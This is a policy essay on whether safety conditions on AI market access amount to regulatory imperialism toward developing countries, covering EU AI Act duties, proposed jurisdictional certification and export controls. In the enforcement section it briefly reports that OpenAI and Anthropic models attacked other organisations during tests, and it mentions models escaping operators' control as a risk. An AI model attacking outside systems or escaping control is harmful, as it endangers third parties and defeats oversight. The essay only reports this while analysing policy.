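# Whether safety conditions on AI market access amount to regulatory imperialism toward developing countries

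## What the charge of regulatory imperialism says and how to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are able to pose serious risks to public safety. Such a model might help someone plan a biological or cyber attack, or escape its operators' control, and the damage could spread beyond the country where a company trained it. Some proposals address these risks through trade. Under safety-conditioned market access, a government lets AI models, AI-based products or AI inputs such as advanced chips cross its border only if the developer, or a whole country, meets stated safety requirements. An AI safety club is a group of states that share such requirements and give one another better trade terms than they give outsiders.

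The states best placed to write these conditions have large markets, or control the chips and the leading models. Few developing countries (low- and middle-income states, which differ widely in what they can do with AI) have either advantage. This imbalance underlies the charge of regulatory imperialism, which is that powerful states write rules to serve their own priorities and use market power to impose those rules on states that had no real say.

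### The Brussels Effect

Critics first made the charge against European Union law, and most still direct it there. They object to the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms and governments want access to the EU market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, distinguishes two routes. On the de facto route, a company builds everything to the EU standard because that is simpler than running a separate European version, so people in Lagos or Lima get the European product with no change in their own law. On the de jure route, a foreign legislature uses the EU law as a template. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, spread by both routes. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired Brazil's data protection law of 2020.

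Conditions on market access work only if sellers need the market. The big American technology firms need Europe. Meta earns 22% of its revenue there and Apple 24%, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*.

Crum doubts that the EU's AI Act will spread to other countries as the GDPR did, and offers a rival account called experimentalist governance, in which regulators facing a new and uncertain problem watch one another, copy what seems to work and leave the rest. This makes the charge of imperialism harder to prove, because a Kenyan statute that resembles a European one looks the same on paper whether its drafters copied it under pressure or because they thought it was good.

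### Where the phrase comes from

Writers have applied the phrase to digital rules since at least 2020. In March of that year, Cara Mannion published an article on "data imperialism" in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*, about the GDPR and African e-commerce. In May, Robert Atkinson published "Resisting Europe's Regulatory Imperialism" in the magazine *Latin Trade*. Manne and Auer (2022), in *Brussels Effect or Brussels Defect*, gave a more measured warning to South Africa, India, Brazil and Turkey, which were considering rules modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest online platforms.

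The fullest statement of the charge so far is ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, which the Center for Data Innovation published in January 2026. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The report says that unnamed "others" have rightly criticised the EU for imposing its rules by coercive means. Its endnote cites Atkinson, who has been ITIF's president, according to EDA's *Robert Atkinson*, a profile on the site of the US Economic Development Administration. So the phrase has a rather short history, part of it within one organisation.

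### The market-liberal version

ITIF argues that the Brussels Effect is coercion and that talk of shared values hides this. The GDPR applies to organisations outside Europe that handle Europeans' data. Personal data can flow freely out of the EU only to countries with an adequacy decision, which the European Commission alone makes when it finds a country's protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Both rules put pressure on other countries because those countries depend on trade with the EU. ITIF cites Mannion's figure that the EU accounts for 40 percent of South Africa's e-commerce trade.

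The EU's adequacy decisions are the strongest evidence for the charge. ITIF cites a study in which countries that obtained adequacy saw digital trade rise by up to 14 percent, including trade with other adequate countries. Of the 16 decisions that ITIF counted in mid-2025, two had gone to countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all passed GDPR-style laws but had no adequacy decision, though Brazil and Kenya were in talks. If this account is right, a country has to adopt rules written elsewhere to qualify for the trade benefits, and may still not receive them after doing so.

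Yet ITIF also grants that the EU "has every right to regulate its internal market". It objects because outsiders get no chance to shape rules the EU hopes to make global.

South African critics make the charge more angrily. In September 2025 the Free Market Foundation and two partner groups launched a report, asking in its subtitle whether the Brussels Effect was "an imperialism of expedience". The foundation's accompanying article, *The 'Brussels Effect' and imperialism of expediency* (2025), argues that Europe wrote its rules for rich, mature economies and now exports their logic to poor ones, where compliance costs crush small firms and protect European companies from new rivals. It also says that South Africa's privacy act follows the GDPR, its competition authority echoes the Digital Markets Act, and its AI policy framework leans subtly towards the AI Act.

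Two points weaken the argument when it is applied to AI. First, the Free Market Foundation (FMF) blames South African politicians for "lazy" copying at least as much as it blames Brussels. In its *New FMF report cautions against SA lawmakers uncritically adopting EU regulation* (2025), co-author Martin van Staden warns policymakers not to make themselves complicit. It is odd to call it imperialism when a country copies EU laws out of convenience. Second, South Africa may not have copied the AI Act at all. ITIF names South Africa and India as countries that have avoided AI Act-style rules. The draft policy that followed the framework spread AI oversight among existing sector regulators, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), whereas the EU has a single law for all AI systems. The government had withdrawn the draft by May 2026, according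 to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026).

Both organisations object to regulation in general. ITIF argues at length that the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act have hurt Europeans. If so, the rules are bad for everybody, and giving Kenya a say in Brussels would not fix them. In TechCentral's *Apeing Brussels is no way to unlock South Africa's AI potential*, Van Staden had already called the premise of regulating AI questionable. A month after the Brussels report, the Free Market Foundation (2025) launched another about South Africa's tobacco bill, this time objecting to the influence of overseas NGOs and the World Health Organisation. The Foundation is open about its outlook, and its *Half a century of advancing progress through freedom* (2025) describes it as one of Africa's oldest classical liberal think tanks.

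The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* acknowledges corporate, foundation and individual supporters without naming them. ITIF's *Our Supporters* does name them, and lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA as each having given more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Several of these companies build frontier models or supply the chips for them, so safety conditions would bind them early. The FMF's backers are harder to establish. Tobacco Tactics' *Free Market Foundation*, a watchdog's profile, traces corporate membership by British American Tobacco's South African arm back to 2000 and describes long patronage by the Rupert family, which has large tobacco interests. But the profile's evidence stops in 2018 and the FMF no longer publishes its donors, so it is unclear who pays for its work on digital rules. According to The Critic's *Martin van Staden*,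 van Staden is also listed as a fellow by the Initiative for African Trade and Prosperity, one of the FMF's partners in the Brussels report.

ITIF's case that big platforms drive growth in poor countries relies on impact studies from Google about Brazil, Meta about Indonesia and Amazon Web Services about Malaysia. All three companies, or their parents, donate to ITIF. This does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to check the figures carefully.

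### The anti-colonial version

Writers on "digital colonialism" use similar language to make a different complaint. They object that foreign technology companies, backed by powerful states, own the infrastructure and data that poorer countries rely on and take most of the value. They worry about corporate power at least as much as about foreign law, and they often propose more regulation as the remedy.

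The Institute for Security Studies' *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa prioritising human security* is close to this view. The institute, an African think tank, asks who owns African data when much of it is stored in data centres outside the continent, and wants guardrails to prevent great-power politics from overriding the interests of African citizens. It cites Rwanda's decision to treat much of its open data, including financial and social security records, as a national asset. ITIF, by contrast, lists rules that keep data within a country among the main harms that GDPR-style laws spread.

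The two versions also differ on the EU's role. *Regulating competition in African digital markets*, a paper accepted by the *German Law Journal* in 2025, finds an important alignment of interests between the EU and African jurisdictions in reining in American technology giants, which would make Europe a possible ally. *South Africa's Restrictive AI Policy Entrenches Stagnation* (2026), written for African Liberty by a co-author of the FMF report, instead treats light American regulation as the model, on the grounds that it let OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI lead the world. Critics of digital colonialism see that lead as the problem.

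The two camps do agree in criticizing adequacy decisions under the GDPR. An essay in Privacy Laws & Business calls adequacy a gatekeeping mechanism that arranges data flows along familiar geopolitical lines, and observes that no African country had a decision as of 2025, even though South Africa had deliberately modelled its law on the GDPR. The camps agree on little else. A minister could quote both against an AI safety club, but they would disagree sharply about what to do instead.

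### How far the record goes

Most African and Indian criticism concerns AI governance in general or the EU's digital rules, and hardly addresses market access conditioned on safety. ITIF's evidence is mainly about privacy law. In the discussion published in United Nations University's *Learning from Global Majority* (2026), Latin American, African and Asian experts supported context-specific approaches and cooperation among countries of the South, which is advice on how to govern AI rather than a judgment on anyone's import conditions. It is fair to apply the charge to a club that trades market access for frontier safety, but doing so goes beyond what these critics say.

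The critics also do not show that Africa is indifferent to AI safety. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African-led body, has recently worked on a paper towards an African agenda for AI safety and a hub on AI safety, peace and security.

None of the critics discussed here speaks for the African Union or the Indian government, and only official documents could show either's position on safety-conditioned access. ITIF says that India and South Africa have avoided rules like those in the AI Act, but its sources are an article from a law firm and one from a think tank. Avoiding such rules at home also doesn't show what a government thinks of another country's conditions on market access.

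### Why influence alone is not imperialism

The EU, for example, limits pesticide residue in imported fruit and can turn away South African oranges that exceed the limit. The growers had no vote on it. They may change what they spray across the whole orchard, including the trees whose fruit they sell at home, and a small grower may find the testing too expensive and stop exporting. The rule therefore influences growers outside the EU and, in a sense, harms some of them.

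Few people would call it imperialism, and even some strong critics of EU regulation would not. Zulu (2025), who works for the FMF, argues in *EU regulations stifling SA's small farmers and government isn't helping* that rules from distant jurisdictions can hurt South Africa's emerging farmers as badly as any domestic policy failure. Yet Zulu accepts that Europe will legislate for its own objectives, calls this "its prerogative", and leaves it to South Africa to respond.

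The residue limit is tolerable because it regulates the fruit without changing South African law, protects the people who will eat the fruit, applies to Spanish oranges too, and leaves growers who dislike it free to look for buyers elsewhere. The charge of imperialism would become more plausible if the EU demanded that South Africa apply the limit to fruit sold in Durban, held foreign oranges to a tighter limit than its own, or were the only buyer.

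The comparison fits frontier AI less well, because a bad orange harms whoever eats it, while a dangerous model can harm people in countries that never imported it. This gives an importing state more reason than usual to care how developers abroad behave, but it also means the state's rules will tend to reach further into other countries' affairs.

### Six questions to put to a rule

The following test combines the complaints above with an idea from trade law, though no critic sets it out. It is meant for one rule at a time.

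1. Who must comply? A condition on a company asks it to change a product. Some proposals would instead certify a whole jurisdiction, approving or rejecting a country's system of AI oversight, and that asks a parliament to change its laws, including for local firms that export nothing. ITIF's complaint about adequacy is of this heavier kind.

2. Who wrote the rule? Both versions of the charge turn on voice. Affected states may have had a vote, a real chance to amend the text, a consultation after the decisions were made, or nothing.

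3. Whose risks does it address? Model risk is danger that comes from what an AI model can do, such as assisting a biological attack. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use a system: a lender's software shuts people out of credit, or a health chatbot fails in the local language. A rule can be strict about one and silent about the other, and a country may care most about the one the rule leaves out.

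4. Can a state refuse at tolerable cost? Here ITIF pulls against itself. It calls the Brussels Effect coercive, and then says that on AI conformity with the EU "is no longer essential", because the European market offers too little to be worth the rules. If a country can shrug off the AI Act that easily, the AI Act is not coercing it.

5. Does it deepen dependence? Technological dependence is reliance on foreign models, chips or cloud services that a country cannot replace, inspect or bargain over. The FMF says imported rules entrench dependence because only large firms can afford to comply. Critics of digital colonialism would add that a country with no rules at all can be every bit as dependent.

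6. Would a milder measure do? Trade lawyers call this the necessity test: whether a less trade-restrictive measure could reach the same goal. ITIF offers a candidate in the voluntary privacy arrangements of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which let each member keep its own law. Whether something voluntary could contain a model able to help with a biological attack is much less clear than whether it can protect customer records.

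The answers have to be read together. Exporters ordinarily have no vote on foreign rules, which matters little if a country can refuse a rule without losing much, but matters a great deal if refusing would cut it off from chips or models it cannot get elsewhere. A rule can also be bad without being imperialist, if its burdens are too great for the safety it provides. Much of the criticism that ITIF and the FMF make of the EU's digital laws is an objection of that kind.

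## How safety conditions on market access reach a developing country

Suppose a small firm in Nairobi adapts a foreign company's language model to answer customers' emails and sells the service to hotel chains in Germany and Spain. Safety conditions could reach this firm by three routes. The EU could put duties on whoever sells the model or the service. A group of states could refuse the product because Kenya's oversight of AI falls short of their standard. Or the states where companies make the chips and train the models could block exports of both to Kenya. A different party has to comply under each route.

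### Duties on the seller

The EU's AI Act puts duties on sellers, including sellers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their products. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do, so the European Commission sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, typically takes about that much compute. A model that exceeds this threshold but can only transcribe speech does not count.

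The duties fall on the model's provider, which is roughly the firm that develops the model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document how it built the model, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a smaller model under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

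Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Above that threshold, EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious damage across the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Openly licensed models are not exempt from these duties.

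These conditions do not require Kenya's parliament to act. Developers in Nairobi and California have the same duties when they sell in the EU, much as Spanish and South African growers face the same pesticide limit.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The power over market access is worded more mildly in the law than in the headlines. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its AI Office may first open a structured dialogue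 with the provider.

A withdrawal would probably matter more to the Nairobi firm than a fine. If the Commission forced the underlying model off the European market, the firm would lose its German and Spanish clients until it rebuilt the service on another model, even though it had broken no rule.

So far, enforcement has consisted of formal requests for information, which the AI Office first sent in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission questioned several companies about safety, including OpenAI and Anthropic, after both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

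Those incidents started an argument about how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The courts may have to settle the dispute.

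In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that her staff had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that requests for information were the first step and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The same questions were the main enforcement news in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) on 24 November, so the Commission seems not to have fined any developer or kept any model off the market by then.

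### When the Nairobi firm becomes a provider

The model's provider is normally the company that trained it, not the Nairobi firm, but this can change in two ways.

One is heavy modification. The Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant, which as a rule of thumb means that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and a firm that adapts a model usually leaves the number of parameters alone. To use a third of the compute, it would therefore have to train on about a third as much data as the original developer did. If the original developer used 15 trillion words, the Nairobi firm would need about 5 trillion, far more than a few years of hotel emails contain.

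If the firm does not know how much compute the developer used, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it does not. A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only what it changed, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the firm also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present.

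The other way is easier to trigger by accident. Some developers may forbid any use of their model in the EU to avoid dealing with EU law. If a developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way" and the Nairobi firm builds the model into a service for European clients anyway, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document a model it did not train and summarise training data it has probably never seen. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the firm would also face the systemic-risk duties.

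The firm can avoid this by reading the licence and choosing a different model. Still, a foreign developer can shift the whole burden onto a Kenyan company with one line in a contract. The rule has a sound purpose, since without it anyone could bring an unchecked model into Europe through a third country, but the burden falls on the firm least able to carry it.

The Nairobi firm provides the finished service regardless of who provides the model, and the AI Act has separate rules for such services. Those rules depend on how the service is used. A firm whose assistant answers customer emails has much lighter duties than one whose assistant sorts job applications. The guidelines on models are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

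### Certifying a country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious approach called jurisdictional certification, the most detailed plan for approving whole countries. It covers only civilian AI and concentrates on frontier models.

The process would start with a new standards body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators. The IAIO would then certify only countries that had adopted the standards in their own law and could enforce them reliably. Kenya, for example, could enact a model statute and still fail certification because it had too few inspectors.

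The IAIO's members would apply pressure through their own trade laws, since the IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would ban imports of AI products connected with uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

Trager and colleagues then suggest an option that would make the system much harder to ignore. After some lead time, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Sanctions usually depend on governments' will to impose them, and each government is tempted to leave the trouble and cost to others. Under this rule, enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to stop it. But such an agreement would be harder to launch, and it could unravel if one or two large markets left.

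Under the import rule, a developing country that joined the club mainly to protect its exporters would also have to enforce the club's standards against its neighbours. If Kenya obtained certification and Uganda did not, Kenya would have to turn away the Ugandan AI products that the rule covers, even if it saw no danger in them.

### The three licences

The standards could require each country to run a licensing system. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences.

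The first is for developing and deploying a frontier model, with a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Before training, the developer would have to tell its national regulator what data, training methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside party would assess the model's risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. This would include requiring measures against copying and harmful modification.

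A firm that trains models with more than a certain amount of compute would also need a licence for itself. The paper gives no figure for this threshold. To get the licence, the firm would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules in the past.

The third licence is for data centres, with a suggested threshold of 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. Operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, protect their systems against attack, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI firms or for unlicensed projects.

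The suggested threshold for models is a tenth of the one at which EU law presumes systemic risk, although Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it as training methods improve. The Nairobi firm would still be unlikely to need any of the three licences, since it trains nothing on that scale and owns no data centre. The data-centre licence would probably matter first in a developing country, because a national computing project could reach 1,000 chips without aiming to build a frontier model.

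The larger burden would fall on the Kenyan state, which would need a law, an agency and technical staff to issue licences that few Kenyan companies might ever request.

### The monitoring service

Trager and colleagues call such a regulator "infeasible for smaller or less developed states to create or maintain". They propose a monitoring service in which the IAIO would, at a government's request, check that country's firms directly, while the government would still impose any penalties. The country would save the cost of setting up a technical agency, running it as the standards changed, and keeping its cybersecurity up to date. The IAIO could also send experts to help a country build its own regulator.

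Much of the case that developing countries could join cheaply depends on this service, yet the paper lists it as an optional element of the regime. Without it, Kenya would have to either build an expensive agency or lose market access. How heavily a real proposal would burden developing countries therefore depends partly on whether its text includes the service and who pays for it.

A harsher option is for certified states to require firm-level monitoring, by the IAIO or a leading AI state, as a condition of taking part in the trade arrangements. Kenya would then have to accept foreign inspection to trade. The paper itself calls such measures "extraterritorial" and says they would probably be controversial and might make certification less attractive.

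### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The plan borrows from three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and if the American regulator finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization audits countries on shipping, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force examines whether countries have laws against money laundering and whether those laws work, and it publicly lists the countries with weak systems.

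These examples show that certifying countries is normal practice and that poorer countries can get help with it. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, the aviation body's staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a failed aviation audit mainly hurts one industry, whose planes are easy to identify, while AI goes into many kinds of products and customs officers can't see it. How much a failed AI audit would hurt depends on which products the import ban covers, and the paper does not settle that.

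### Two versions of the import ban

The rule in the paper's main discussion of imports would admit only AI products "whose supply chains involve only IAIO-certified jurisdictions". A later summary of the regime instead requires that any AI used in developing the product be "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction". These conditions give opposite results for the Nairobi firm, even though they read like paraphrases of each other.

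If the EU and the United States belong to the IAIO, Kenya is not yet certified, and the firm builds on an American model, Germany must refuse the service under the supply-chain wording because Kenya is a link in the chain. Under the training wording, Germany can accept the same service because an American company trained the model in a certified country.

If Kenya and the United States both had certification, the product would pass under either wording, and if the model came from a lab in an uncertified country, the product would fail under both. The wordings therefore give different results only for firms in uncertified countries that build on models from certified ones. Many software companies in developing countries would probably start in that position, since few have the means to train a large model themselves.

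Even the training wording leaves unclear whether fine-tuning counts as training. Firms often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data. If fine-tuning in Nairobi counts, the product would still fail the condition unless the firm rents computers in a certified country to do it. A drafter could fix this by borrowing the EU's one-third rule, so that only very heavy modification counts as training a new model.

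The training wording matches the danger fairly closely, because a frontier model gets most of its capabilities during its original training. It would also spare countries whose firms only adapt models. The supply-chain wording has the advantage of covering adaptation, which can also be dangerous. Trager and colleagues point out that systems built on top of a large model can transform its capabilities. A firm might also remove the developer's safeguards, on purpose or by accident.

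That is a reason to check risky adaptations, but not a good reason to bar every product developed even partly in an uncertified country. The supply-chain wording treats the email assistant as being as worrying as a model stripped of its safeguards. The rule's main attraction is that it presses governments to join, because a country's exporters stay locked out until it does. Trager and colleagues say they want this "strong incentive". This pressure also most exposes the rule to the charge of imperialism, since Kenya would have to change its laws to restore a firm's market access, even though the firm's product may pose no unusual danger.

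The scope of the ban is just as unclear. The abstract refers to goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, which is broader than "relevant AI products". Read literally, this could cover roses from a Kenyan grower who uses local AI software to schedule the harvest. The ban is probably not meant to go that far, given the paper's focus on frontier AI, but a treaty or customs law would have to exclude such cases explicitly.

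### From proposal to agreement

Jurisdictional certification of AI is still a proposal, and no International AI Organization (IAIO) exists. The EU requires sellers to comply with its rules but does not assess whether a country such as Kenya has an adequate AI regulator.

Trager and colleagues do not think a treaty is strictly necessary. A group of like-minded governments could start the organisation and write its certificates into their own trade laws, and other countries could join later. They wanted a global summit to set milestones, then agreement on the structure within six months. They also consider a smaller club whose members set standards for themselves. The club could start sooner because its members would trust one another with sensitive information, but Trager and colleagues warn that states outside it would see its standards as less legitimate.

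Those who want a treaty have a reason to include trade in it. Trager and colleagues cite research on international treaties which found that agreements enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports trade incentives in general, but drafters cannot use it to choose between rewarding members with better terms and shutting everyone else out. In November 2026 Uuk reported that Brussels was looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Such a deal would raise the problems described here only if it made trade depend on compliance, in which case a Kenyan negotiator would first need to check the wording of any import rule.

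### Conditions on exports

The last route applies the condition to what a developing country wants to buy, such as chips, access to a model, or the model itself. Governments already coordinate controls of this kind through groups that cover missile technology and materials that could go into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members tell one another about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut each other, so a buyer whom one member refuses cannot simply go to another.

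Under Trager and colleagues' plan, certified states could require certification for exports of AI inputs, models and products. Kenya could meet every standard and still not get AI chips, because an exporting government might refuse for other reasons, including geopolitical ones. This weakens the bargain considerably, since a country that changes its laws to qualify would reasonably expect something in return.

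The formal duty to comply falls on the exporter, such as an American chip company that needs its government's permission to sell, but the buyer bears the consequences and often can do little about them. The Nairobi firm could document its service perfectly and still lose access to the model because the Kenyan state lacked a certificate.

The firm would also lose more than its European business if the United States cut Kenya off from the model. If Spain barred the email assistant, the firm could still sell it to hotels in Mombasa, but without the model it would have nothing to sell there unless it found another that was good enough.

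The effect on the firm depends on how it gets the model. If it uses the model over the internet, the developer can end the service at once. If it has already downloaded the model, it can probably keep running its copy, and the export ban will deny it only later versions. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that only one owner can have at a time. A ban on chips would affect Kenyan data centres first and the firm later, as local computing power became scarce or outdated.

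Governments have already put part of this into practice. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, though it does so unilaterally and for several reasons besides AI safety. No group of states has yet made a country's access to chips and models depend on an international certificate of AI oversight.

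## Who writes the conditions

In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Call is a voluntary declaration produced at a meeting he had hosted two weeks earlier. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders" had signed it. If large markets adopted his proposal, those signatories would have set terms for sellers everywhere else.

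Who really wrote a safety condition depends on who was present when officials drafted it, who could vote on it or block it, whose tests and incident reports the drafters relied on, and who can change the text later. Press releases tend to list the signatories, but that list is a poor guide to who had these roles.

### The meeting in Paris

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency's guest list had heads of state or government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and the American treasury secretary. Executives of seven AI companies took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sierra Leone was the only low- or middle-income country on the list. The meeting followed up on talks at the June summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

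Sierra Leone's presence proves little about whether it helped write the text, because diplomats usually settle such texts before the leaders arrive. The drafts would be better evidence, since they could show whether Sierra Leone asked for a clause and got it.

Most of the burden falls on companies that build frontier models. They promised to publish their systems' capabilities and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the systems, and to include ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. These commitments would require little of a Nairobi firm that adapts someone else's model.

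It is less clear whom Macron's condition would bind. If companies must accept the principles before they sell, the condition works much like the EU's duties on sellers. If countries must accept them, Kenya would have to endorse a text that others wrote or see its exporters shut out.

The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, but signing it does not by itself let a government amend it. This hardly matters while the text is voluntary, since a government that dislikes it can ignore it. If large markets later make trade depend on the text, governments that had no reason to fight over its wording in November would then have one, along with a strong case for reopening it.

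### The Call for Control

Developing countries are more visible in an earlier declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The signatories want companies to test frontier models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, tell one another about serious incidents, and help every region obtain scientific expertise and evaluations it can trust. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed levels of capability.

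Representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. None of the countries was low-income in the World Bank's mid-2025 grouping. Kenya was lower-middle-income, and Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye were upper-middle-income. The other 15 were high-income: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

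The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). By late November, support had grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill (cited in Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

The signatures of William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa make it hard to argue that only rich countries care about frontier AI safety. Developing countries had also backed earlier statements. In November 2023 the UK government listed Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Six months later, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. Nine of the signatories named in the UK government's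 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* were low- or middle-income countries: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons.

Still, signing a declaration requires very little of a government. Nick Moes, who runs the non-profit The Future Society, welcomed the Call for Control but said governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources to act on it, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026). The signatures also don't show how a government ranks frontier risk among its worries about AI.

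The Call for Control does not mention trade. Kenya agreed that companies should test their models before release, but not that Germany may refuse Kenyan software because Kenya lacks a certificate. Ruto's signature therefore does not show that Kenya consents to an AI safety club. But critics who describe frontier safety as a foreign preoccupation have to explain why he signed.

### Why India stayed out

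India's absence is more puzzling because it had endorsed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in an Indian newspaper, notes that India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Call's signatories share much the same concern and want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". The commentator recognises this too, and concludes that India preferred to keep its options open.

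Relations with Washington may partly explain why India did not sign. India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains. In September the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. India would have risked some irritation in Washington by signing and received nothing binding in return. This explanation is a guess, and neither commentator cites an official one, but it fits India's record better than the idea that its government thinks the danger is imaginary.

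The list is also hard to read as a split between rich and poor countries, because Japan, Britain and France are not on it. Macron, who did not sign in September, was promoting his own declaration by November.

The Indian Express article, by a defence and technology policy adviser, recommends that India join any open framework but accept oversight only if it gets fair access to computing power and models. The adviser also wants a stronger Indian AI safety institute, so that Indian evaluators help shape the tests.

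### Whose tests count as evidence

If a rule requires a model to be "safe", somebody has to decide which tests show that. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, do much of this work. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to make their institutes' work compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. All ten were high-income countries. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) expresses the hope that the benefits of AI will be "shared equitably around the globe".

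Kenya was not among them. It joined when the network formally began work in San Francisco that November, and was the only launch member that was not a high-income country. That was early for a developing country, but richer states had already written down the network's purpose.

Membership has given Kenya a practical benefit. In 2025 the institutes jointly tested how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili. A developer in California has little commercial reason to run that test, and a Kenyan regulator would struggle to run it alone. For the same reason, the UN's scientific panel on AI has since urged countries to test systems in their own languages.

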